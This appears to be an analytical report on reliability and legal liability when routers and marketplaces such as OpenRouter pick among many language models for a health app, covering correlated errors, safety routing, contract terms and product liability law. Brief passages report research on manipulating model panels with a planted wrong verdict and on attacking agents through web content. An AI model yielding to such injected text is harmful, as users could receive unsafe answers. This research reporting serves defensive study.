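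A prompt tuned for one model can also make another perform worse. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt that most improved its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the puzzle scores of five of the seven others, while a prompt tuned for a different model improved all seven. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped tuned prompts among 11 models on a test of logical inference and found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. That average loss is small, and chess and logic are very different from medical advice. Still, a company can't tell without testing whether its prompt will work well on other models.

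Filters have the same problem. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) took eight models' responses to 6,795 harmful queries and measured how often a filter changed its verdict when it also saw documents retrieved for the query. Responses written by Gemma-7B caused the fewest changes for two versions of Llama Guard and the most for a filter based on GPT-oss-20B. A company therefore needs to test each filter with each model whose answers the filter will check, which for a marketplace with 400 models could mean up to 400 combinations per filter.

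Switching models in the middle of a conversation creates a similar mismatch, because the new model has to continue from text that another model wrote. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tried this with every ordered pair of nine models, changing the model just before the last turn. A switch that hurt performance in one direction could be harmless or even helpful in the other. Switches among GPT-5 variants made almost no difference. On a test where instructions build up over several turns, switching mainly affected how well the new model followed them. In a health app, one such instruction could be "answer for a child of three".

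### Errors that a panel shares or adds

A panel of models can be more reliable than a single model because one can correct another's mistake. Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, exactly two models are wrong on 2.7% of questions (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) and all three on 0.1% (0.1³), so the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If they always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 10%, and the customer pays for three models without getting more reliability than one would provide.

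Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three models get the same 5% of questions wrong, and each errs independently on the rest often enough to bring its total error rate to 10%. The majority answer is then wrong about 5.8% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind can bring that rate down towards 5% but no lower.

Several studies find that different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored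 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 gave the correct answer.

Chen measured how often all the models in a pool fail on the same question. All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. No router or vote could have answered those problems correctly, because no model did. An estimate based on the usual statistic, the average correlation between pairs of models, would have been only about 2.1%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

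The form of the question also mattered. At least one model correctly answered each of Chen's 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, all the models missed the same 10. With four options, at least one model in a large pool will usually guess right. People asking about medicine don't supply options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often a panel of models would fail together on their questions.

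Voting can also reduce accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models and found that, on the harder questions, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member. Two weaker models can outvote a better one. But when the members were about equally good, a panel of different models beat repeated answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Measuring how often a panel's members make the same mistake isn't enough to choose a good panel. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that a rate calculated only from questions that every member got wrong doesn't show whether the panel answers more questions correctly.

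Chen's limit applies to systems that return one of the members' answers. A panel like OpenRouter's Fusion writes a new answer, so it could in principle correct an error that all its members made, but it could also add a new one. If one model recommends 5 mg twice a day and another 10 mg once a day, a careless merger could produce 10 mg twice a day, which neither model recommended. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports a milder added error, in which the final answer sometimes contained remnants of the models' internal discussion, such as criticism of a rival draft. The same panel did better than single models in four of the six categories of a test for manipulative behaviour, though its smaller members sometimes added noise.

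A system that combines models can fail even when one of them gives the correct answer, because the lead model may ignore it. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a lead model consulted several others before acting. When one of them recommended a dangerous action, a safer recommendation was also available in 84% of tasks, but it decided the outcome in only 25%.

Members of a panel also tend to receive the same text, so one mistake in it can mislead them all. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) had six models judge whether content was harmful, then showed them a message giving the wrong verdict. The panel's false-alarm rate rose from 43% to 100%. These errors only blocked harmless content, but a medical panel could fail for the same reason. If a privacy filter removes a child's date of birth before the question reaches the panel, all the models may agree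 on an adult dose.

### How routing can make a system safer

A router can also send risky requests to the model best able to handle them. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT's router would send some conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to reasoning models, because these followed safety guidelines more consistently in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) reports that the router was doing this by October 2025, but that many of these conversations would instead go to GPT-5 Instant so that users got help faster.

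Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that certain cybersecurity requests flagged in Opus 5 go to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and that the user sees a notice and the name of the model that answered. The reasoning is that each model's safeguards should match what it can do. A less capable model is less useful for attacking a computer network, but it's more likely to get a dose wrong. A router that sends requests to weaker models can therefore be safe for one kind of risk and unsafe for another.

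There is also evidence that routing between safety filters can work. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to recognise cases that a small filter gets wrong and a large one gets right. The router sent about a fifth of cases to the large filter, and the two filters together performed about as well as the large one alone. This makes good filtering cheaper, which could persuade more companies to use it, but it doesn't show that a router can choose the safest model to answer a question.

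In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested safety routers using 44 models' responses to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained a router on some categories and tested it on the others, since a safety router has to cope with dangers it hasn't seen. They also corrected an unfair comparison in a major routing benchmark, which compares routers with the single model that did best on the test itself. No customer could have known in advance which model that would be. Choosing the model with hindsight lowered harm by only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points when training and test requests came from the same categories, but by 4.5 to 11.3 points when the test categories were new, enough to make a useful router look like a failure.

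With all 44 models in the pool, the single model chosen in advance gave harmful responses to 11.3% of requests in the new categories, and the router cut this to 8.2%. With only two models, the figures were 23.0% and 22.3%. These averages slightly overstate the benefit of routing, because in 82% to 91% of trials the router sent every request to the model a customer would have picked without it. The least harmful of the 44 models also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

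Routing reduced harm even less for agents, which read web pages, emails and other material as they work. On a test of agents attacked through such material, Bhatti and Vaddina found that a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, because the router has to choose a model before the malicious text arrives.

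## What the contracts say: disclaimers, passed-down terms and indemnities

None of the routers in these tests removed every harmful answer, so someone has to bear any losses caused by those that remain. The companies in the chain settle much of this in advance, through standard contracts that many customers accept with a click. Suppliers use disclaimers to avoid making promises about their products, and caps to limit how much they can owe. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, and in these contracts the customer often gives it.

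### OpenRouter's standard terms

In the dosage example, the app company has a contract with the router and perhaps with nobody else in the chain. OpenRouter's standard terms, last updated on 31 August 2026, are a reasonable guide to such a contract. A customer that uses a model also accepts the provider's terms for that model. Section 5.1 requires the customer to review them before using the model, although OpenRouter warns that the terms it links to may be wrong or missing. Providers can change their terms, and a customer that keeps using the model accepts the new version.

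Under section 5.2, the customer must make its own users and customers follow OpenRouter's terms, the documentation and each model's terms. If a user of the health app breaks a model developer's rule, the app company is solely responsible, and OpenRouter can cut off the company's access. Passing terms down gives developers some control over people they never deal with. For example, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to tell users that factual statements in the output need independent checking. If those terms apply to Claude models on OpenRouter, a health app that uses one should show its users that warning.

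Section 5.6 of OpenRouter's terms makes the customer "solely responsible for selecting the Models", for its settings, and for deciding whether each model suits the customer's purpose, including regulated, high-risk or customer-facing use. In section 16, OpenRouter declines to promise that any output is suitable for medical use. It leaves the customer to evaluate outputs and arrange human review and safeguards.

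Customers have less freedom to test than that duty suggests. OpenRouter bans "red teaming" (attacking a model to make it misbehave) without prior written approval, which often takes five business days. The app company can ask a thousand dosage questions and check the numbers without permission, but it needs approval to test whether a hostile document could change the dose.

OpenRouter's terms limit its liability to a customer to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. A customer that wins in arbitration gets at least $1,000. OpenRouter does not indemnify its customers, but section 15 requires them to cover, without a cap, OpenRouter's losses and legal costs from any claim connected with their use of the service.

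Model providers can also rely on some of these clauses, including the indemnity and the cap. It isn't clear how much this helps them, because both clauses list only OpenRouter, its staff and its affiliates as protected.

### The enterprise agreement

Companies that commit to a minimum yearly spend can sign OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), last updated on 22 June, in which OpenRouter promises that the service will work as its documentation describes. The documentation's *Auto Router* page describes the customer's list of allowed models as a hard restriction. A customer whose request went to a model outside the list would therefore have a claim.

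The remedy is small, though. OpenRouter must correct the fault promptly. If it can't within 60 days of written notice, the customer may end the contract and recover prepaid fees for the remaining period. Section 8.4 makes this the customer's only remedy for a broken warranty, so the customer would get nothing for an injury the misrouted answer caused. The warranty also doesn't cover accuracy, so if an allowed model gives the tenfold dose, the service has still worked as documented.

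OpenRouter does indemnify enterprise customers, but only against claims that the service itself infringes a patent, copyright or trade secret, and not against claims about a model's output. In return, the customer indemnifies OpenRouter against third-party claims arising from inputs, outputs, and anything the customer does in reliance on an output. Each side's ordinary liability is capped at 12 months' fees. OpenRouter's liability under its indemnity, or for a breach of confidentiality, is capped at $500,000. The customer's indemnity has no cap here either.

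OpenRouter accepts responsibility for its subcontractors, but section 11.10 states that model providers are not subcontractors. OpenRouter also uses the word "provider" for companies that host models, so the exception probably covers them too. If so, OpenRouter would not answer for a host that ran the model badly, even though OpenRouter's software chose the host.

### When the router chooses the model

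Sections 5.1 and 5.6 of the standard terms suit a customer that names one model, because it can read that model's terms and test the model before deciding whether to use it. They are a poor fit for the Auto Router, which by default considers every model in its pool and evaluates new ones as they ship. OpenRouter tells customers that they therefore "don't need to track every release", but a customer that follows this advice cannot review each model's terms before using it, and learns which model answered only afterward.

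Neither contract contains specific terms on automatic model selection. The closest is section 6.9 of the standard terms, on uploaded files, which refers to a provider that the customer selects "or that is selected on your behalf". OpenRouter evidently knew that customers do not always choose the provider themselves, but did not write that into section 5.6.

OpenRouter could argue that the customer selected the models by choosing the Auto Router and deciding how far to restrict it. That seems fair for a company that limited the pool to five models it had tested, but it is a strained reading for a company that kept the default settings and left the choice of model to OpenRouter. OpenRouter could also argue that the router is itself the "Model" the customer selected, since it lists its routers in the model catalogue. However, section 1 of the terms describes models that customers reach through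 third parties' interfaces, and the Auto Router is OpenRouter's own.

OpenRouter's terms are governed by New York law, and New York courts, like others, sometimes read an unclear standard term against the company that wrote it. (Anthropic's terms prevent this argument by stating that neither party counts as the drafter.) But even if the app company won this argument, it could still recover very little, because the disclaimer and the cap apply no matter who picked the model. A narrow reading of section 5.6 would remove one of OpenRouter's defences but not these two, which are the main ones.

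Section 5.6 also mentions only models. Nothing in it makes the customer responsible for the choice of host, which OpenRouter usually makes too.

A customer can make section 5.6 true by restricting the pool to models it has reviewed. The customer can list exact dated versions, and an account setting stops individual requests from overriding its list. According to the documentation, however, the main Auto Router and its experimental version each read only settings sent under their own label, and silently ignore restrictions sent under the other's. A company could therefore think it had confined dosage questions to three tested models while the router was still choosing from the whole pool. Because section 5.6 also covers configuration, OpenRouter would have a good argument that the mistake was the customer's.

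Some routers avoid the conflict by design. In LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]*, the customer assigns models to each tier and the software chooses only among those, so a clause like section 5.6 would describe the arrangement accurately.

### What model developers and clouds promise

OpenAI's current business agreement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers its API, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms. The clauses on warranty and evaluation in the table below are the same in OpenAI's May 2025 version and in an April 2026 edition for US federal buyers. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) lists the current exceptions to the liability cap, which match those in the 2025 version. The details on copyright and AI agents come from OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November.

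| Contract | Warranty on output | Supplier's indemnity | Cap on supplier's liability | Customer's duty to test or supervise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, standard | None | None | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Evaluate outputs, arrange human review and safeguards |
| OpenRouter, enterprise | None on accuracy; the service works as documented | Intellectual property claims about the service, not the output | 12 months' fees; $500,000 for indemnity and confidentiality | Sole responsibility for any use of output |
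| OpenAI, API | None on accuracy; the service works as documented | Intellectual property claims, including about output | 12 months' fees; no cap on indemnities, gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Evaluate accuracy; supervise agents |
| Anthropic, direct | None | Intellectual property claims, including about output | 12 months' fees; no cap on indemnities | Evaluate outputs, consider human review, warn users |
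| Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock | None | Same as direct | Same as direct | Same as direct |

None of these suppliers offers an indemnity for harmful output. OpenAI or Anthropic might defend the health app company if a publisher sued because an answer copied a paragraph from a medical textbook, but neither promises to defend it if the patient sues over a harmful answer.

Even the copyright promise may fail once an intermediary is involved. OpenAI withdraws it when someone has modified the output or used the output with products that OpenAI did not provide. Anthropic has a similar exception, to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. A panel that merges answers from both companies' models combines each company's output with a product that company did not provide. It is also uncertain whether the "customer" that the developer promised to defend includes an app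 company that buys through a marketplace, or only the marketplace.

OpenAI states that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and customers who use them that way must comply with the laws that apply. Customers who authorize OpenAI's agents to act are responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them as closely as the possible consequences require.

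The two developers ask for different indemnities in return. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to its own application, which would include a claim that the health app injured someone. Anthropic asks the customer to cover less, only claims related to the inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. An app company that had followed the rules would have a better argument for refusing to pay Anthropic's costs than OpenAI's, though Anthropic might reply that a claim about a dosage answer relates to the user's question, which is an input.

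On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running many developers' models, the seller depends on the model. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells the Claude models there, on terms dated 18 August 2025 that closely follow its terms for direct customers. Amazon sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, and classes them as "Third-Party Content" under Alibaba's licences and Amazon's service terms. An application that switches between Claude and Qwen on Bedrock therefore switches sellers, possibly several times in one conversation.

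Large software companies also build other developers' models into their products. In January 2026, ServiceNow, which makes software that large companies use to run internal operations, signed a three-year deal to integrate OpenAI's models into its platform. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reported that the contract's terms were not disclosed, so ServiceNow's customers can't see how the two companies divided the risk of a harmful answer. ServiceNow may have negotiated better terms than OpenAI's standard ones.

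The US government got better terms from OpenAI, in a version of the contract that its purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026. That version drops the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI, and the cap on OpenAI's liability no longer applies to injury or death caused by its negligence. The customer is still solely responsible for evaluating outputs. OpenAI can evidently offer its service on these terms, but a start-up with a health app is unlikely to get them if it asks.

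### What consumers agree to

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six consumer services as of 6 November 2025: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people read each service's terms separately and answered 59 questions about them. In 57 cases, only one reader reported finding relevant information, and in another 29 the two reported different things. An adjudicator then settled the differences with them. Trained readers with a list of questions disagreed this often, so ordinary users will probably miss a good deal.

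None of the six companies gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying users. All six made users liable for outputs and accepted no liability themselves. None explained how users could meet that responsibility when they can't inspect or control the model. All but DeepSeek acknowledged that a consumer's local law applies. Pandit and colleagues argue that such terms are probably unfair under EU consumer law, but their analysis of the terms can't establish how a court would rule.

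These were consumer terms, whereas API customers are mostly businesses, which the law usually protects less. But business terms divide responsibility in much the same way. A person who takes medical advice from a chatbot and a company that builds a health app each accept responsibility for checking answers that the supplier will not guarantee.

### Following a €200,000 loss

Suppose the injured user in the dosage example has losses of €200,000, and a court orders the app company to pay. The company had paid OpenRouter €6,000 over the previous 12 months under the standard terms. (For simplicity, one euro equals one dollar.)

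If OpenRouter's disclaimer holds, the app company recovers nothing from OpenRouter. If an arbitrator decides the disclaimer does not bar the claim, the cap still limits recovery to €6,000. The enterprise agreement would raise the cap for a company that spent more, but only for claims other than breach of warranty, and the app company would still have to overcome the disclaimer of accuracy.

The user might sue the router instead. If the router loses, pays the €200,000 and spends €40,000 on lawyers, it can claim €240,000 from the app company under the indemnity. Section 15 contains no exception for OpenRouter's own fault, although a court might refuse to enforce the indemnity if that fault was serious. A small app company may also be unable to pay the full amount.

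| What happens | App company bears | Router bears |
|---|---|---|
| User sues the app company, and the router's disclaimer holds | €200,000 | €0 |
| User sues the app company, which recovers the full standard cap | €194,000 | €6,000 |
| As above, under an enterprise agreement with €120,000 in yearly fees | €80,000 | €120,000 |
| User sues the router, and the app company honours the indemnity | €240,000 | €0 |
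| User sues the router, and the app company has only €50,000 | €50,000 | €190,000 |

The first row seems the most likely outcome under either of OpenRouter's contracts. If the app company has only €50,000 and no court holds anyone else liable, the injured user is not compensated for the other €150,000.

The host and the developer pay nothing in any of these rows. The app company probably has no contract with the host. Its only link to the developer of an open-weight model may be a public licence such as Apache 2.0, which provides the model "as is" and excludes the developer's liability for damages. The app company could still sue either of them outside contract, but it would have to show what they did wrong, and the evidence may be gone, as with the missing logs and host settings. The router may have a claim against the host under a contract the app company has never seen.

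### Why an injured stranger is not bound

A contract binds those who agreed to it. The app company accepted OpenRouter's cap, so the cap limits what the company can recover. The user made no such agreement and can sue OpenRouter for the full €200,000 if the law gives them a claim, and the indemnity only affects who pays in the end.

OpenRouter's enterprise agreement also gives no rights to outsiders, including end users, so a patient can't rely on its promise that the service works as documented. Any claim the patient brings has to rest on general law, such as the rules on negligence or defective products.

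If the health app passes down each model's terms and makes its users accept them, a developer could argue that the injured user agreed to its disclaimer. That argument is weaker against a consumer who never saw the terms, and EU law restricts how far a company can exclude liability for injuries. The argument fails if the user gave the medicine to their child and the child was injured, because the child never agreed to the terms.

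### The business case for disclaimers

Suppliers have a good reason to refuse this risk. They know little about their customers, and the same general-purpose model may answer one question about a poem and the next about heart medicine. Suppose a supplier charges €0.002 per answer and one answer in ten million leads to a €200,000 injury. The expected loss is €0.02 per answer, ten times the price. Most customers' questions are far less dangerous, but a supplier that covered every injury at a single price would have to make poetry apps pay for the risk from health apps.

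The app company knows its users ask about medicines, so it can check every dose against a table, send some answers to a pharmacist, and buy insurance for that use. OpenRouter states that its caps and disclaimers divide the risk between the parties and are part of the bargain, and its prices presumably reflect this. Such clauses are also common in online services, and ConductAtlas found similar liability clauses on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

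This reasoning works best for risks that the customer can see and control. The app company can judge whether a dosage feature needs a pharmacist, but it can't check the precision at which an unknown host ran the model. With the Auto Router's default settings, it also doesn't know beforehand which model will answer. OpenRouter has live data on hosts and chooses among them, yet its standard disclaimer covers its own bad choice of host as fully as a bad decision by the customer.

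The disclaimers also protect careless suppliers. OpenAI lifts its liability cap for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. OpenRouter's and Anthropic's caps have no such exception, though New York courts generally don't let a grossly negligent party rely on a cap. A router that ignored repeated warnings about a dangerous host might therefore lose its protection, but one that made an ordinary mistake in choosing the host would probably keep it, leaving the app company to pay.

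## Component and finished product in liability law

An injured user who isn't bound by the router's contract still needs a legal claim. One possibility is product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if nobody was careless. The user in the dosage example would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

Most products contain other companies' parts, so the law distinguishes a finished product from its components. If a car's brakes fail because the brake maker used bad steel, the injured driver can usually sue both the carmaker and the brake maker. If the brakes were sound but the carmaker put them on too heavy a vehicle, the driver can usually sue only the carmaker. In the dosage example, the app would be the finished product, and the model, the router and the host's service would be components. This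 assumes the law treats them as products, which is less certain for software than for brakes.

### When a component supplier is liable in the United States

Each US state has its own product liability law, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 5 makes the seller of a component liable in two situations, which Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers* describes:

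- The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
- The seller substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The seller of a sound component generally isn't liable for the finished product and has no duty to warn about its dangers, according to an article from The Florida Bar. In a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, people had died using a generator, and the claimants argued that Fuji should have warned users about its risks. The district court found that Fuji had made only the engine and owed the dead users no duty under section 5.

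The Restatement becomes law only where a state adopts it. The Tennessee Supreme Court did so in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* quotes the California Supreme Court on much the same rule. Ohio's version also covers a component that is "dangerous", according to Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine*. Under New Mexico's jury instruction, NMOneSource's *13-1423. Strict products liability; component part*, the test is instead whether the part was substantially unchanged in the finished product, or was in a condition in which the supplier could have expected someone to use it.

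The New Mexico test would matter if a host had caused the wrong dose by running an open-weight model at low precision. The developer would argue that the host had changed the model. The user would reply that hosts routinely do this, so the developer should have expected it.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida considered whether the component rule could apply to Google, which had supplied AI technology for Character.AI, an app for talking with AI-generated characters. A 14-year-old boy had died by suicide less than a year after he began using the app. His mother sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies.

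The plaintiff alleged that the model behind the app originated at Google and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. She also alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app and provided the cloud infrastructure the app needed. Google objected that the complaint identified no proprietary Google component in the app and no substantial role in integrating one, according to *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025). The court still allowed the claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed.

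Character Technologies argued that product liability didn't apply to its chatbot because it was software, not a tangible good. The court rejected this argument, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. But the court treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

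Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it". No court decided whether that was true. The ruling was on the pleadings, when a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are correct and asks only whether they would support a claim. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the evidence about Google's role.

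Commentators nevertheless read the decision broadly. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from a group that represented the mother, described the core issue as whether the language model was a defective product. The ruling was narrower, because the product it discussed was the app. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that any developer who lets others build on its model might now be strictly liable for whatever they build. Developers might then stop offering their models to outsiders. But the mother alleged that Google, which supplied the model, had also helped build it into the app, which is much more than selling access.

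### Whether selling access through an API is enough

It would be hard to show that a developer substantially participates in its customers' products by selling access through a general API. Every customer gets the same interface, instructions and sample code, and the developer may never learn what a particular customer has built. The law firm Hodgson Russ notes that companies selling off-the-shelf components often avoid liability if they aren't substantially involved in designing the end product.

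The Tennessee court cited comment e, part of the official explanation of section 5, on the limits of the rule. Under that comment, a supplier that helps redesign a product to accept the supplier's part may be participating substantially, but technical advice about the part isn't enough on its own. A developer that trained a special version of its model for the health app, or helped design the app's dose checks, would therefore be more exposed to liability than one that only sold tokens. OpenAI's deal to integrate its models into ServiceNow's platform may be closer to participation, depending on what OpenAI's staff actually do.

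A claimant who argues that the model itself is defective doesn't have to show that the developer took part in integrating it into the finished product. In many states, though, a claimant who challenges a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The alternative might be a model with more training on medical questions, or one that declines to state doses. The developer would answer that every model makes mistakes, that it warned customers to check facts, and that the model was good enough for general use.

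Fischer (2002) found that cases about component suppliers often look contradictory, and cites an older Restatement's example of a supplier of raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic. That supplier would be liable, although suppliers of raw materials seldom are. Arsenic makes the beans dangerous in anyone's coffee, whereas a model that is unreliable on medicine doses does no harm in a poetry app. This suggests that a company that uses the model for health questions is the one making the dangerous choice. The comparison with arsenic is stronger if the model confidently gives ten times the correct dose in any app where someone asks about medicine.

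The distinction in *Garcia* between defects in an app and expressions within it creates another obstacle. The health app's failure to check doses against a table resembles the missing age checks in that case, so a court could treat it as a defect in the app. The sentence containing the wrong dose looks more like an expression. A model sold through an API has few features apart from the text it produces, so the distinction protects its developer more than it protects the app company. Eric Goldman's blog calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The distinction would be difficult to apply to a model whose training made wrong doses more likely.

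### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product. It defines a component broadly, as any tangible or intangible item, or any "related service", that a company integrates into a product or connects with it. A related service is a digital service without which the product couldn't perform one of its functions. A remote model would fit this description if a health app couldn't answer questions without it, so a model can be a component without running on the user's phone.

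The new rules apply to products that a company places on the EU market or puts into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier products. A health app first released in October 2026 would therefore normally remain under the old rules, even if it injured someone in 2028. Which rules apply is less clear if that app starts using a model released in 2027. The new model may be just a new component in an old product, or it may change the app so much that the app counts as a new product.

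Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The directive bars countries from adopting stricter or weaker rules on the matters it covers, with a few exceptions. One exception lets some countries exclude the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

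#### Who can be liable

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A product isn't defective solely because a better one exists, so the user couldn't win just by showing that a more expensive model would have given the right dose.

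| Company | When it is liable | Candidate in the dosage example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | The product is defective, including because of a component integrated under the manufacturer's control | App company |
| Seller under its own brand | It puts its name on the product and so presents itself as the manufacturer | App company, even if a contractor wrote the app |
| Manufacturer of a component | Its defective component, integrated under the product manufacturer's control, made the product defective | Router, host or model developer |
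| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer of the defective product or component is outside the EU | Company that brings a foreign app or model to the EU market |
| Modifier | It substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it | Host, or a company that retrains the model |
| Distributor | The user can't identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked | Relay or marketplace |
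| Online platform for consumer sales | As for a distributor, if consumers would think that the platform itself, or a trader under its control, supplied the product | App store |

A manufacturer has control over a component if it integrates the component itself, consents to another company doing so, or can supply software updates, directly or through someone else. The app company wrote the code that connects its app to the router, so it would struggle to deny that it consented to the connection. If it left the Auto Router on its default settings, it also agreed to let the router choose from a changing pool. That makes it harder to argue that it never consented to an unfamiliar model the router added last week.

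Control also affects how long the app company remains responsible. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the cause was software, an update, a missing safety update or a related service under its control. If the router began choosing worse models six months after the app's release, the app company couldn't avoid liability by proving that the original version was safe.

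Where product safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, a change must meet two conditions to count as one. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. A host that reduced a model's precision so far that the model started to get doses wrong might meet both conditions and count as the manufacturer of the modified model. If the developer had foreseen reduced-precision copies in its risk assessment, the host would have a good argument that it had not substantially modified the model.

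#### Getting at the evidence

Under the directive, a claimant with enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In the dosage example, a screenshot and medical records might be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical records in a form that is easy to understand.

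If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, and a tenfold dose from a health app may qualify. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or a causal link between the defect and the injury, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

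A company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so a host that deleted its logs long before the claim would have no logs to hand over. The directive doesn't clearly treat routine deletion as a failure to disclose. The user would then have to rely on the rule about technical difficulty. The disclosure duty falls on defendants, so if the user sued only the app company, the directive wouldn't require the host to produce anything.

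The user might learn the host's name from the app company's routing record and could then sue the host as well. The three-year time limit for suing starts only once the user knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. A user who learns late which host ran the model could therefore still have time to sue it. The user must usually sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if an injury took a long time to appear.

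#### Sharing the bill

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable, which means the user can claim the whole amount from any of them. If the user's losses are €200,000 and the app company has only €50,000, the user could collect the remaining €150,000 from a router that was also liable, even if the app company was mostly to blame.

No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. OpenRouter's disclaimer and cap therefore wouldn't reduce what OpenRouter owed the user, even if the user had accepted its terms.

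The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others, which is called recourse. Suppose the app company pays the full €200,000, and a national court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the app company, 30% to the router and 20% to the developer. The app company could normally recover €60,000 from the router and €40,000 from the developer, and would bear the remaining €100,000 itself. If the router's contractual cap of €6,000 applied to this claim, the app company would recover only €46,000 and bear €154,000.

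It is uncertain whether such a cap would apply. The directive bars recourse against a micro or small software company if the manufacturer that used its component agreed to waive that right. The app company could argue that this special rule would be pointless if large suppliers could get the same protection from their standard terms. The router could point to another article, which leaves recourse to national law, which often upholds contracts between businesses. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. The figures for linked companies count too, so a router that belongs to a large payments company wouldn't qualify.

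### What product liability leaves out

The directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The directive therefore covers software that calculates a wrong dose but not an e-book that prints one. A chatbot's answer has features of both, because the user reads it as text but software generated it to answer that user's question.

In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that inaccurate advice in a printed newspaper didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An Austrian paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a skin reaction. An app company could use this decision to argue that a wrong dose is only bad information. The user could reasonably answer that a person wrote the newspaper's advice, whereas the health app's software generated the dose, and that generating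 safe answers is part of what people use the app for. The new directive expressly includes software, which supports the user's reading but doesn't settle the question. Claims for defamation or careless misstatement follow separate rules.

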